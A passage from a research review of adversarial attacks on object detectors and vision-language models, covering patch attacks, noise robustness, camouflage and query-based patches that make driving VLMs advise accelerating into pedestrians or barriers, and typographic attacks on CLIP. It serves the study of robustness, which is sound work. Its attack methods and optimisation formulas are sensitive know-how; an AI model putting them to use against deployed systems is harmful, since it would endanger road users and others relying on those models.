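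Cools and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied pretraining data make a model more resistant. Their main evidence is that one Google model was less resistant than the other, which they attribute to its having been trained only on ImageNet-1k. But both models were first trained on the same 14 million images, and the weaker one was then trained further. The additional training may have made it less resistant, or the patch used against it may have been more effective because it was optimised for a third more steps.

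Resistance does not increase consistently with the amount of training data across the four models. DINOv3 learned from about 120 times as many images as the best Google model and failed more often. It did better than the original DINO, but the two differ in both training method and dataset. Separating these causes would require at least one model trained on 1 million labelled images and another trained on 14 million unlabelled ones. With only four models, one patch each and a single random seed, even the ranking could be partly due to chance.

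The ASR here also includes people the model misses without any patch. One of the paper's tables shows that DINOv3, after fine-tuning, recognised only 68.6% of the people in unpatched pictures, although another table gives its accuracy as 94.2%. If the first figure is right and the patch never helped the model find anyone, the patch made the model miss 49% of the people it would otherwise have recognised (33.8 of 68.6 percentage points), which is much closer to the best model's 40%.

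Cools and colleagues did not test a gray or random patch for comparison, but they list this as future work. This control matters more here than in most studies because the patch is large enough to cover much of the person.

### Ordinary noise, layer by layer

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, including GLIP, YOLO-World and a retrained Grounding DINO, on photographs degraded with ordinary noise rather than adversarial patterns. The main kinds of noise were pixelation, the shimmer of hot air, and motion blur. It measured robustness as the share of its score on clean photographs that a detector kept on degraded ones.

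To find where the damage arises, the researchers followed the image through each detector:

1. They fed in a clean photograph and a degraded copy of it.
2. They recorded the features at four depths in the backbone, again after the layers that combine scales, and again after the model had mixed in the text.
3. At each of these points, they plotted the features in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that puts similar feature vectors close together.
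4. They compared the two clouds of points. If the clouds overlap, that part of the model represents the clean and degraded pictures in much the same way. If they separate, the noise has changed the features.

In the UMAP plots, the clouds of features lay further apart in the backbone's shallow layers than in its deep ones, and different detectors showed similar separation at similar depths. The layers that combine image scales changed this separation little. The clouds moved closer together at the stage that mixes in the text. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the exchange of information between image scales at the same stage, rather than to the text, because changing the wording of prompts hardly affected robustness. Judging overlap by eye on a UMAP plot is imprecise because reducing features to two dimensions distorts the distances between them.

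As a more direct check, they added 2.4 million trainable parameters to GLIP's backbone, froze everything else and trained the additions on driving photographs. On pictures of driving in bad weather, GLIP's score rose from 33.8 to 36.1, about the same as after training all 232 million parameters (36.0). On artificially foggy street scenes, it rose from 21.4 to 28.2, compared with 26.9 after full training. Changing the backbone alone can therefore bring most of the available improvement, at least on driving scenes.

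Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones were about equally robust, whatever the rest of the design. On COCO, robustness correlated with model size at 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the noise, but with pretraining dataset size at only 0.35 to 0.42. The effect of the backbone is clearest in GLEE, a detector family trained in the same way with three different backbones. After the first stage of training, the version with a small convolutional backbone kept 54% of its score under pixelation, while the two with large transformer backbones kept 82% and 88%.

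These results can't rule out an effect of pretraining, because a backbone has usually been pretrained before it is used in a detector. Detectors that share a backbone often share that pretraining too, and GLEE's three backbones may differ in pretraining as well as in size. The study does suggest that, once the backbone is chosen, further pretraining on boxes and captions makes little difference to how a detector handles noise.

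### Four versions of GLIP

GLIP has four versions with the same Swin-T backbone, and both Pathak et al. and Nguyen et al. tested them. Version A was trained on the labelled boxes of Objects365. Version B was trained on the same data but mixes image and text features in more of its layers. Version C has the same design as B, with training data that also includes images with phrases tied to regions. The final version added captioned images from the web.

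| GLIP version | Score kept under pixelation | AP lost to borrowed noise, two surrogates | AP lost to borrowed noise, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 9.10% | 13.57% |
| B | 50% | 7.33% | 11.34% |
| C | 55% | 6.80% | 10.20% |
| Final | 56% | 7.07% | 10.47% |

The pretraining data grew several times over from B to the final version, while the design stayed the same. The loss from borrowed noise fell by less than one point in either column, and the final version did no better than C. The change from A to B, a new design with no added data, reduced the loss by about two points. The extra data helped somewhat more under pixelation, raising the share kept from 50% to 56%.

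This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining than any other result in the three studies, and it gives little sign that more pretraining data helps against attacks. But even version B had broad pretraining on Objects365, so the comparison doesn't show how a model with no pretraining would do. The noise was also made on other models, and the versions might rank differently if an attack were optimised on each one separately.

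### Why resistance to noise may not carry over to attacks

Pathak and colleagues' noise was the same for every model, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever change does the most damage to one particular model. A simplified detector shows how much this matters. Suppose its confidence is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, all the weights have the same size $w$ (some positive, some negative), and each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an optimiser can push every pixel in the direction that lowers the score:

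$$\Delta_{\text{random}}\approx\varepsilon\,w\sqrt{n},\qquad \Delta_{\text{optimised}}=\varepsilon\,w\,n.$$

With 10,000 pixels, a weight of 0.001 and a limit of 0.04, random noise typically moves the score by 0.004 and the optimised change moves it by 0.4. A confidence of 0.90 would drop to about 0.896 with the noise and to 0.50 with the optimised change. Real detectors are not linear, so the ratio will differ, but a detector can withstand almost all random noise of a given strength and still fail under an attack of the same strength.

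Nguyen and colleagues found that YOLOv3 withstood random noise better than Faster R-CNN but did worse under TOG, a direct attack. With the same limit on how much each colour value could change, Faster R-CNN lost 5.85% of its AP to random noise and 55.59% to TOG, while YOLOv3 lost 2.84% and 60.22%.

The order of two open-vocabulary detectors reverses even more sharply between pixelation and patches. Under pixelation, Pathak and colleagues found that the smallest YOLO-World kept 14% of its score and Grounding DINO with a Swin-T backbone kept 60%. Liang and colleagues' patches succeeded against YOLO-World 18.2% of the time and against the smaller Grounding DINO 63.6% of the time. The reversal is uncertain because of the doubts about the attack on YOLO-World, but nobody could have predicted the patch results from the noise results.

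The information that pixelation and blur remove also differs from the information a patch adds. Both destroy fine texture, so a detector that recognises people by their coarse outline will still perform well. An attacker can respond by printing large shapes that disrupt the outline.

Measuring resistance to noise is still useful, because a physical attack reaches the model through an imperfect camera, and a detector that handles blur well will miss fewer people for reasons unrelated to the patch. But a noise test can't replace a test with an optimised pattern.

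### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would compare copies of one detector that have the same architecture and number of parameters but differ in pretraining. One copy's backbone would start from random weights, another's from weights pretrained on ordinary labelled photographs, and a third's from weights pretrained on a broad collection of images and text. Because the copies would share an output format, the experimenter could use the same suppression term for all of them.

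All the copies would then train on the same data for the final task. YOLO-World and YOLO11s, the close pair in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, may not meet this condition, since the pretraining of YOLO-World left out COCO's images. The copy with random weights would need longer training to reach a similar accuracy. If it never did, the experimenter could still adjust for the difference with a measure that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, called effective robustness:

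$$\rho = a-\beta(c).$$

Here $a$ is a model's score under attack, $c$ is its clean score, and $\beta(c)$ is the attacked score expected of a model with that clean score, estimated from many models. If detectors that score 60 on clean images usually score 20 under attack, one that scores 26 has an effective robustness of $26 - 20 = 6$. Pathak and colleagues found that more accurate detectors usually keep a larger share of their score under noise, so without this adjustment a pretrained copy might look robust only because it is more accurate on clean images.

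The patch size, the range of rotations and lighting, and the weight on printability should be the same for every copy. The number of optimisation steps should be allowed to vary, because ten steps can be plenty for one model and far too few for another, as EBAD's failure on DETR suggests. It would be fairer to run the attack on each copy with several starting patterns and learning rates, continue until the patch stops improving, and keep the strongest patch. Every copy would also need a gray-square control.

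The experiment should also test each finished patch on every other copy of the model, to show whether broad pretraining makes a model harder to attack or only protects it from patches made for other models. Repeating the experiment with a larger backbone would show whether the result depends on backbone size.

A smaller experiment would need no new training. Versions B and C of GLIP and the final version already share a design, so a researcher could optimise a patch for each and compare the results.

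## Patches and camouflage against driving models built on VLMs

Some experimental driving systems use a VLM to choose the manoeuvre. The VLM describes the road in words from the camera image and recommends an action, such as braking. The small VLMs that Liang and colleagues attacked failed by dropping or misplacing bounding boxes, but a driving VLM can also fail by detecting a pedestrian and recommending acceleration anyway.

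### Posters beside a simulated road

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three VLM-based driving models in the CARLA simulator. All three use only cameras and have public code. Dolphins answers in free text, and its language model draws on the image features through dedicated attention layers. OmniDrive passes the features through a small converting network and adds 3D coordinates to its text. LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, then chooses an action with either a fast process or a slower analytic one. Each model has 7 to 9 billion parameters, more than any model in Liang and colleagues' benchmark.

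The team built two scenes. In one, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a patch one metre square fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. The patch is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a billboard patch 2 m wide is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. Neither patch covers the pedestrian or the barrier.

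The attack is query-only, which means that the attacker can send images and read the answers but has no access to weights or gradients. The researchers estimated a gradient by trial and error, with a method called Natural Evolution Strategies:

$$g=\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[L(p+\sigma\epsilon_i)-L(p-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $L$ is the loss, each $\epsilon_i$ is a random pattern, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pattern added to or subtracted from the patch. If adding a pattern lowers the loss and subtracting it raises the loss, the patch moves towards that pattern. The paper reports about 6,000 queries per patch, based on 20 patterns, two trials for each and 150 rounds. It also describes averaging each trial over five random shifts and changes of brightness, which would bring the total to 30,000 if every copy needed its own query. The smaller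 patch has almost 800,000 colour values, so 20 random patterns give only a rough direction for updating it.

### Scoring three kinds of text

The optimiser needs one number for each answer, whether the answer is a paragraph or a structured list. Fernandez and colleagues ran every answer through CLIP's text encoder and compared the resulting vector with that of a target sentence. For the crosswalk, the target told the driver to accelerate because the road was clear. The loss is

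$$L=1-\frac{e_{\text{answer}}\cdot e_{\text{target}}}{\lVert e_{\text{answer}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{target}}\rVert},$$

so it falls as the answer's meaning approaches the target's. This works for any model that writes text, but it is a crude guide to safety. A warning not to accelerate because the road isn't clear shares most of its words with the target and may have a similar vector.

The reported success rate is the share of frames, taken every half second during the approach, in which the model recommends the unsafe action. To measure object detection, the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" or "barrier". All figures in the table are percentages of frames.

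| Measure | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice without a patch, both scenes | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Unsafe advice with a patch, crosswalk | 73.1 | 71.8 | 68.4 |
| Unsafe advice with a patch, highway | 79.2 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Pedestrian mentioned without a patch | 92.3 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| Pedestrian mentioned with a patch | 21.2 | 34.8 | 48.2 |
| Barrier mentioned without a patch | 88.5 | 91.2 | 87.4 |
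| Barrier mentioned with a patch | 47.9 | 58.3 | 52.1 |

Over both scenes, the attack success rates were 76.0% for Dolphins, 73.5% for OmniDrive and 75.0% for LeapVAD, too close to rank the models. OmniDrive had the lowest overall rate but was the easiest to fool between 10 and 25 m, where the car has to commit to an action. LeapVAD's rate in that range was 8 to 16 points below the others. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to LeapVAD's list of critical objects, but the three models also differ in image encoder, language model and training, so their explanation is a guess.

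The keyword search is an imperfect measure of detection because it only checks which words appear in a model's output. It would count "there are no pedestrians" as a detection, and a model might omit a pedestrian that it could have identified in response to a direct question. Even so, Dolphins' drop from 92% to 21% is too large for wording alone to explain.

### Is it the pattern or just the poster?

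At the point where the car must decide to brake, the bus-shelter patch covers 5 to 7% of the camera image's width. Dolphins takes images 336 pixels wide, so if the software shrinks the whole frame to fit, the patch is only 17 to 24 pixels across and loses most of its detail. Some of the effect may then come from having any bright, strange panel at the roadside, and Fernandez and colleagues did not test a random pattern in the same panel for comparison.

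*Off the Rails* (2026) includes this control, a random texture, in attacks on four other driving planners. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four, while the random texture left their collision rates unchanged. The random texture still had a 100% success rate on one planner, which the researchers dismiss as spurious. An attack's success rate can therefore reach 100% without any increase in collisions, and the control is needed to detect this.

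It is also unclear which patch each model faced, because the method section describes querying only Dolphins. A follow-up removes this doubt. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, made a separate patch for each model and showed it to all three. These are the success rates at the crosswalk:

| Patch made for | Shown to Dolphins | Shown to OmniDrive | Shown to LeapVAD |
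|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Patches made for one model fooled another in 58 to 72% of cases, a much higher rate than for most transfers between small detectors. The researchers attribute this to similar image encoders, classing Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based and OmniDrive's encoder as a more distant variant. The raw rates don't fit that account well. LeapVAD's patch fooled OmniDrive more often than it fooled Dolphins, and LeapVAD was more vulnerable to OmniDrive's patch than to Dolphins'. A shared weakness to any conspicuous poster would also produce high transfer rates, and the follow-up has no random-pattern control either. But patches made for Dolphins or OmniDrive fooled their intended model 10 to 26 percentage points more often than borrowed patches did, so optimisation clearly matters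 for those two.

Fernandez and colleagues ran only five trials per scene for each combination. They also tested a defence that combined several models' predictions, which lowered the attack success rates by 8 to 15 points but left them at 58 to 64%.

### Errors that last for seconds

A car can ignore a detector's mistake that lasts a single frame, but the errors in the first study lasted longer. The longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaged 6.2 to 6.9 frames for OmniDrive and 7.1 to 7.8 for LeapVAD, depending on the scene. Dolphins averaged 7.4 on the highway, and its runs reached five frames or more in 80% of trials. At two frames per second, a run of six lasts about three seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h covers 25 m.

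The highway figures don't seem to fit the drive as described. The billboard is visible from 80 m away, a distance a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for about seven frames, but LeapVAD's average run was 7.8 frames. The car may have slowed down, or the sampling may have started earlier.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not help, because the wrong answers stay consistent for more frames than that. They didn't test such a filter, but the conclusion follows from the length of these runs of consistent wrong answers. There is also no sign that memory corrected the errors, since LeapVAD, which adds remembered examples to its prompt, had the longest runs.

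This doesn't settle whether reasoning over several frames could help, because the patch stayed in view throughout the approach. A better test would hide the patch in some frames, say behind a passing bus, and check whether a model that had already reported the pedestrian kept braking once the patch came into view. Even without an attacker, there is reason to doubt that models reason well across frames. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, found that the models with the best visual understanding were not necessarily the best at reasoning about how a scene develops over time.

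### Paint aimed at the features

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used full access to the driving model Dolphins to optimise paint for a whole simulated car. They had to work out what the paint should target, because a VLM's advice is a string of tokens that changes with the question, whereas a detector has a confidence score that paint can lower.

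Their solution was to attack earlier in the model. The encoder turns the image into features, and a projector converts those features into a form that the language model accepts. At each step, the software renders the car with its ordinary paint and again with the new texture. It then adjusts the texture to make the two sets of features less alike, by minimising

$$L_d=\sum_{l}\frac{\alpha_l}{|Z_l|}\sum_{i\in Z_l}\cos\big(F_l(x)_i,\;F_l(x')_i\big).$$

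Here $x$ is the ordinary picture, $x'$ is the repainted one, and $F_l(x)_i$ is feature $i$ at layer $l$. The set $Z_l$ contains the features that the new texture has already changed most. The weights $\alpha_l$ were 0.4 for the encoder and 0.6 for the projector.

This formula includes neither the question nor the answer. The texture should work across prompts because if the features are wrong, they are wrong for every question about the image. It might also work on other VLMs, since many have similar encoders, but this is unproven. The reported scores are for Dolphins, and Kong and colleagues concede that the attack succeeds mainly when the attacker has full access to the model. The method only pushes the features away from their normal values, so the attacker cannot choose what the model will recommend.

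The comparison included a flat patch called DGA and three whole-vehicle textures, DAS, FCA and RAUCA, all from earlier work on attacking vision models such as detectors. The table shows how often each made Dolphins fail at three driving tasks. The averages are calculated from the three columns because two averages printed in the paper don't match its scores.

| Pattern | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Average |
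|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| DAS | 36% | 16% | 5% | 19% |
| DGA | 28% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78% | 56% | 28% | 54% |

Lou and colleagues' tests of R-PGA did not include this comparison between borrowed textures and one made for the large model under attack. Testing Dolphins with only the borrowed patterns would have given a failure rate of about a quarter or less, but the texture made for it more than doubled that rate. Better sampling of camera angles and distances accounted for some of the increase, though the failure rate still averaged 45% without it.

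GPT-4 also graded the quality of Dolphins' answers, with 10 for the answers on the ordinary car. The grade fell to 8.2 with the random texture and to 4.3 with the new attack. It was 8.4 with FCA, a texture that hides cars from older detectors, so by this measure FCA harmed Dolphins no more than the random texture did.

The whole test was simulated, at distances of 5 and 10 m. The researchers also tried adding faint digital noise to the entire image, which succeeded in only 2 to 8% of cases. This low rate probably reflects a weak digital attack rather than a robust model, since Yahn and colleagues' faint noise badly degraded large detectors.

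### Larger VLMs shown driving scenes

Feature attacks can work against models the attacker has no access to. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, optimised patches on three versions of CLIP and tested them on 12 general-purpose VLMs. Each patch covered about 1% of a driving photograph and made the photograph's features resemble those of a picture with a stop sign. The researchers then asked each model which object would most influence the car's next decision, and counted the attack as successful if the answer matched the false stop sign.

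The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two older patch methods succeeded on between 0.1% and 8.8% across the 12 models. Among the open models, larger ones were not clearly more resistant. The attack succeeded on 38.4% of images with a LLaVA model of 13 billion parameters, 37.2% with a Llama model of 90 billion and 15.4% with a Qwen model of 72 billion. QVQ-Plus, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, was also vulnerable, failing on 29.2%.

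These are transfer results on models from 2024 and 2025, so a direct attack could do at least as much, and the results may not describe current models. The patches are also unusually faint, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, and a printer would have to reproduce the original surface almost exactly for such small changes to survive. However, Guo and colleagues tested their patches in ten real road scenes and show a case in which one worked.

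### Printable patches found by querying

The strongest evidence that printed attacks work against VLMs comes from ordinary scenes rather than roads. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, AAAI 2026) attacks LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 with a patch meant to make the model answer any question with a sentence the attacker has chosen, such as "I don't know".

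The attacker sees only the text that comes back. The search starts from a natural picture, such as a dog, and proceeds in rounds:

1. The software adds several slight random variations to the patch and queries the model with each one.
2. A separate text encoder compares each reply with the chosen sentence.
3. A variation gets a vote of +1 if the similarity exceeds 0.55 and −1 if it doesn't.
4. The patch moves in the average direction of the variations, weighted by their votes.

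Voting uses less information than Fernandez and colleagues' method, which uses how much each trial changed the loss. The votes give no useful direction until at least one variation passes the threshold, so the search depends on getting close early. It could use up to 10,000 queries. Additional loss terms make the patch blend in with its surroundings, and random rotations, stretching and lighting changes are meant to keep it effective when a camera captures it.

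For the physical test, the team printed the patches, pasted them up and took 100 photographs. The table shows how often the model's reply matched the chosen sentence exactly, averaged over classification, captioning and question answering. The digital column shows results on COCO photographs.

| Model | "I don't know", digital | "I don't know", printed | Threat to destroy the world, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
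| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| Flamingo | 84.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.6% | 73.1% | 70.7% |

The attack scored 12 to 14 points lower when printed, a much smaller drop than for the patches that APRICOT's volunteers photographed. The conditions may have been easier, but the paper doesn't list distances or viewing angles for its photographs.

The missing control matters less here than in the driving studies. A model might reply "I don't know" for ordinary reasons, but a plain piece of card would not make it say it wants to destroy the world, so a 70% rate for that sentence is good evidence that the pattern controls the reply. It is unclear whether such a patch would work on a driving model, because the scene would have to stay similar enough while the car approaches, and the four VLMs are old and had no driving task.

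### Bad advice and missing boxes

In a conventional driving system, a detector passes a list of objects to a separate planner. If a patch removes an object from that list, the planner may plan sensibly for a road without it. Another component can sometimes catch the error. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle drove towards a printed stop sign optimised to fool its object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, but a second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it, and the disagreement between the two revealed the attack.

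A driving VLM may produce its description, reasoning and plan from the same image features, so all three can be consistent but wrong. Fernandez and colleagues report fluent descriptions of a clear road that leave out the pedestrian. An engineer who checks the decision by reading such an explanation will find nothing wrong with it.

The plan can also fail while the description stays correct. With the patch in view, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames, if the two rates cover the same frames. On the highway, the same calculation gives at least 27% for Dolphins and 34% for OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Kong and colleagues' texture disrupted planning in 78% of cases and perception in only 28%. A test that checks only whether the model still detects the object would miss many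 of these failures.

A roadside patch has to influence a detector's bounding box from a distance, and Schack and colleagues' patch stopped working when it was too far from its target. But a VLM's advice depends on the whole image, including posters and signs, and if legible words can change that advice, an attacker may not need an optimised pattern. This could make driving VLMs easier to attack from the roadside than small detectors.

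### No small detector for comparison

That suspicion remains untested, because Fernandez and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Liu, Chen and Hu all attacked only VLMs. Kong and colleagues borrowed textures made for other vision models but did not run the same test on a small detector. We can't tell from the 76% success rate against Dolphins whether a conventional system would have done better or worse on the same road. The cause of the weakness is also unknown, since nobody compared attacks on a driving model with attacks on the general-purpose VLM it was made from.

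*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), however, found that VLMs fine-tuned for traffic-sign recognition, lane centring and vehicle detection withstood attacks better than conventional networks. Under attack, the accuracy of the conventional networks fell by 33 to 74%, while that of the VLMs fell by less than 8% on average, without adversarial training. Several of the same researchers later reported the high attack success rates against Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

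The two results can both be right, because recognising a sign is a narrower task than planning a manoeuvre. The attackers may also have targeted different models. If the patterns that lowered the conventional networks' accuracy were optimised on those networks, the VLMs faced only transferred attacks, and Kong and colleagues' results show how much more robust a model can appear under those conditions.

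## Written words that mislead models trained on text

A typographic attack puts a legible word on or near an object so that a model names the word instead of the object. The attacker chooses the word for its meaning and needs no optimiser or access to the model, so the attack is neither white-box nor transferred from another model. Unlike ordinary camouflage, it only works on a model that has learned to connect writing with things.

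The best-known example is from OpenAI's 2021 research on CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh, Olah and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with a handwritten note that reads "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. CLIP classified a dog as a pizza in the same way. The paper's contributor notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read.

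### How a label changes the match

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, set out the calculation:

1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $x$.
2. The text encoder turns each candidate text, such as "a photo of an apple", into a vector $w_i$.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between $x$ and each $w_i$.
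4. It converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(w_i,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(w_j,x)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small number set during training. Here is an invented example with $\tau=0.01$.

| Candidate text | Similarity, plain apple | Probability | Similarity, apple with "iPod" note | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.29 | 99.99% | 0.26 | 4.7% |
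| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.19 | under 0.01% | 0.29 | 95.3% |
| "a photo of a pizza" | 0.18 | under 0.01% | 0.18 | under 0.01% |

The apple is still in plain view, and its similarity has fallen by only 0.03. But the iPod's similarity is now 0.03 higher than the apple's, and dividing by such a small temperature turns that difference into odds of about 20 to 1 ($e^{3}$) in favor of the iPod.

The note raises the iPod score because some features in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". CLIP learns this overlap during training because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and recognising those words helps it match more pictures to their captions.

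Later work looked for the part of the image encoder responsible. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, examined attention heads, the small units in a transformer that decide how much information to take from each square of the image. For a given head and a given direction in its output, let $A_j$ be the share of attention on square $j$, $V_j$ the strength of that direction in the square, and $F$ the attention-weighted average over all squares. The effect of slightly raising the head's raw attention score $s_j$ for that square is

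$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F).$$

The value is large when the head attends to a square that carries more of the feature than average. Liu, Ye and colleagues tried many random directions in each head and looked for heads where the large values fell on squares containing text. They conclude that a limited set of heads carries most of the written word's influence.

### Photographs of handwritten labels

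The largest test on real labels is *SCAM* (2025), by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word or phrase handwritten on a sticky note beside it. The set has 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

As a control, the researchers painted over the writing in each photograph with the colour of the note. The note stayed in place, so any drop in accuracy comes from the writing. Few of the patch studies have such a close control. In a third version, the researchers put the same words back digitally in a standard font.

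Every model had to choose between the object and the written word. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score below that means the model usually chose the word. This format makes the attack somewhat easier, because the written word is always one of the possible answers. A system that compares an image with a fixed list of texts is at less risk if the attacker's word resembles nothing on the list.

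Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-style encoder pairs and found that accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with digital ones. The handwritten attack's loss of strength was small compared with that of APRICOT's printed patches. A word stays legible under changes of angle and light that would destroy fine texture.

They also tested 12 VLMs:

| VLM | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible | Points lost |
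|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
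| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The newest of these models came out in 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how current ones would do.

### More training, more reading

The encoder results show that broad pretraining can make a model less robust to misleading text. The full results include encoders with the same architecture and similarly selected data, but very different amounts of training.

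| Encoder | Training examples seen | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 128 million | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B-32 | 13 billion | 98.9% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B-16 | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% |

The least trained encoder lost no accuracy when the words were visible, presumably because it couldn't read them. After about 100 times as much training, it recognised objects better but was much easier to mislead with words.

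The amount of training does not fully explain the scores, though. OpenAI's original ViT-B-16, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored just 39.7% with the writing visible. SigLIP is a later relative of CLIP with a different training objective. On the same training data, SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and CLIP encoders 69.0%, though each average covers only two models. Encoders that cut the image into smaller squares tended to do worse, perhaps because small squares preserve the letters. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference.

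A larger language model seems to help VLMs resist misleading text. All the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scored 33.9% on its own, yet the 34B version reached 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, even when its single summary vector matches the written word instead.

Westerhoff and colleagues credit the size of the language model for this, but the evidence is mixed. LLaVA's 7B and 13B versions did equally well. The 34B version did much better, but it also uses a different family of language model (Yi). Gemma 3 got worse between 4B and 12B before improving at 27B. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than the 34B LLaVA.

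Replacing the encoder is not a simple fix either. The researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had scored 74.8% on its own, in place of the usual encoder, which had scored 33.9%. The new VLM scored 45.5% with the writing visible, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also did worse with the writing covered (89.7% against 97.2%), so the new encoder may have needed different training settings. The researchers tried only one small language model and did no tuning.

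### Detectors that never learned to read

A closed-set detector such as YOLO11 should not have this weakness. It is trained on pictures labelled with boxes and class numbers, which does not reward it for connecting the word "chair" with chairs. A note on someone's chest may cover something useful for detection, but the meaning of its words should have no effect. Words that regularly appear on the object itself could be an exception. For example, a detector trained on stop signs may well use the shape of the letters in "STOP" as a cue. This argument is based on how the models learn, since neither Westerhoff and colleagues nor Azuma and Matsui tested a closed-set detector.

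Open-vocabulary detectors are harder to classify because they differ in where their image features come from. Azuma and Matsui tested RegionCLIP, whose image encoder is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP's. They used software to write a wrong class name inside every bounding box in two standard datasets, COCO and LVIS. The scores are AP at an IoU of 0.5 for COCO and mean AP for LVIS.

| Test | No added text | Wrong names added | Wrong names added, with defence |
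|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, correct boxes supplied | 65.5 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| COCO, model finds its own boxes | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| LVIS, correct boxes supplied | 50.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| LVIS, model finds its own boxes | 11.1 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

There was no control with meaningless letters, so part of the drop could come from the letters covering the objects. However, the defence changes only the text that the detector compares with the image, and the letters still cover the same pixels. The 16 points it recovered on COCO with supplied boxes must therefore have been lost because of the words' meaning.

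This result may not apply to YOLO-World, which takes only its text encoder from CLIP, or to Grounding DINO, which uses neither of CLIP's encoders. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes Grounding DINO as a Swin image encoder combined with BERT, a text-only language model. However, some phrases in both detectors' training data may have matched writing visible in the images, so the detectors could have learned to read a little. Running them on the SCAM photographs, with and without the writing, would be an easy way to check.

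For detection, the danger also depends on the operator's prompts. If the only prompt is "person", a note reading "chair" hides the wearer only if it lowers the "person" score below the detection threshold. A note reading "person" on a chair could more easily create a false detection.

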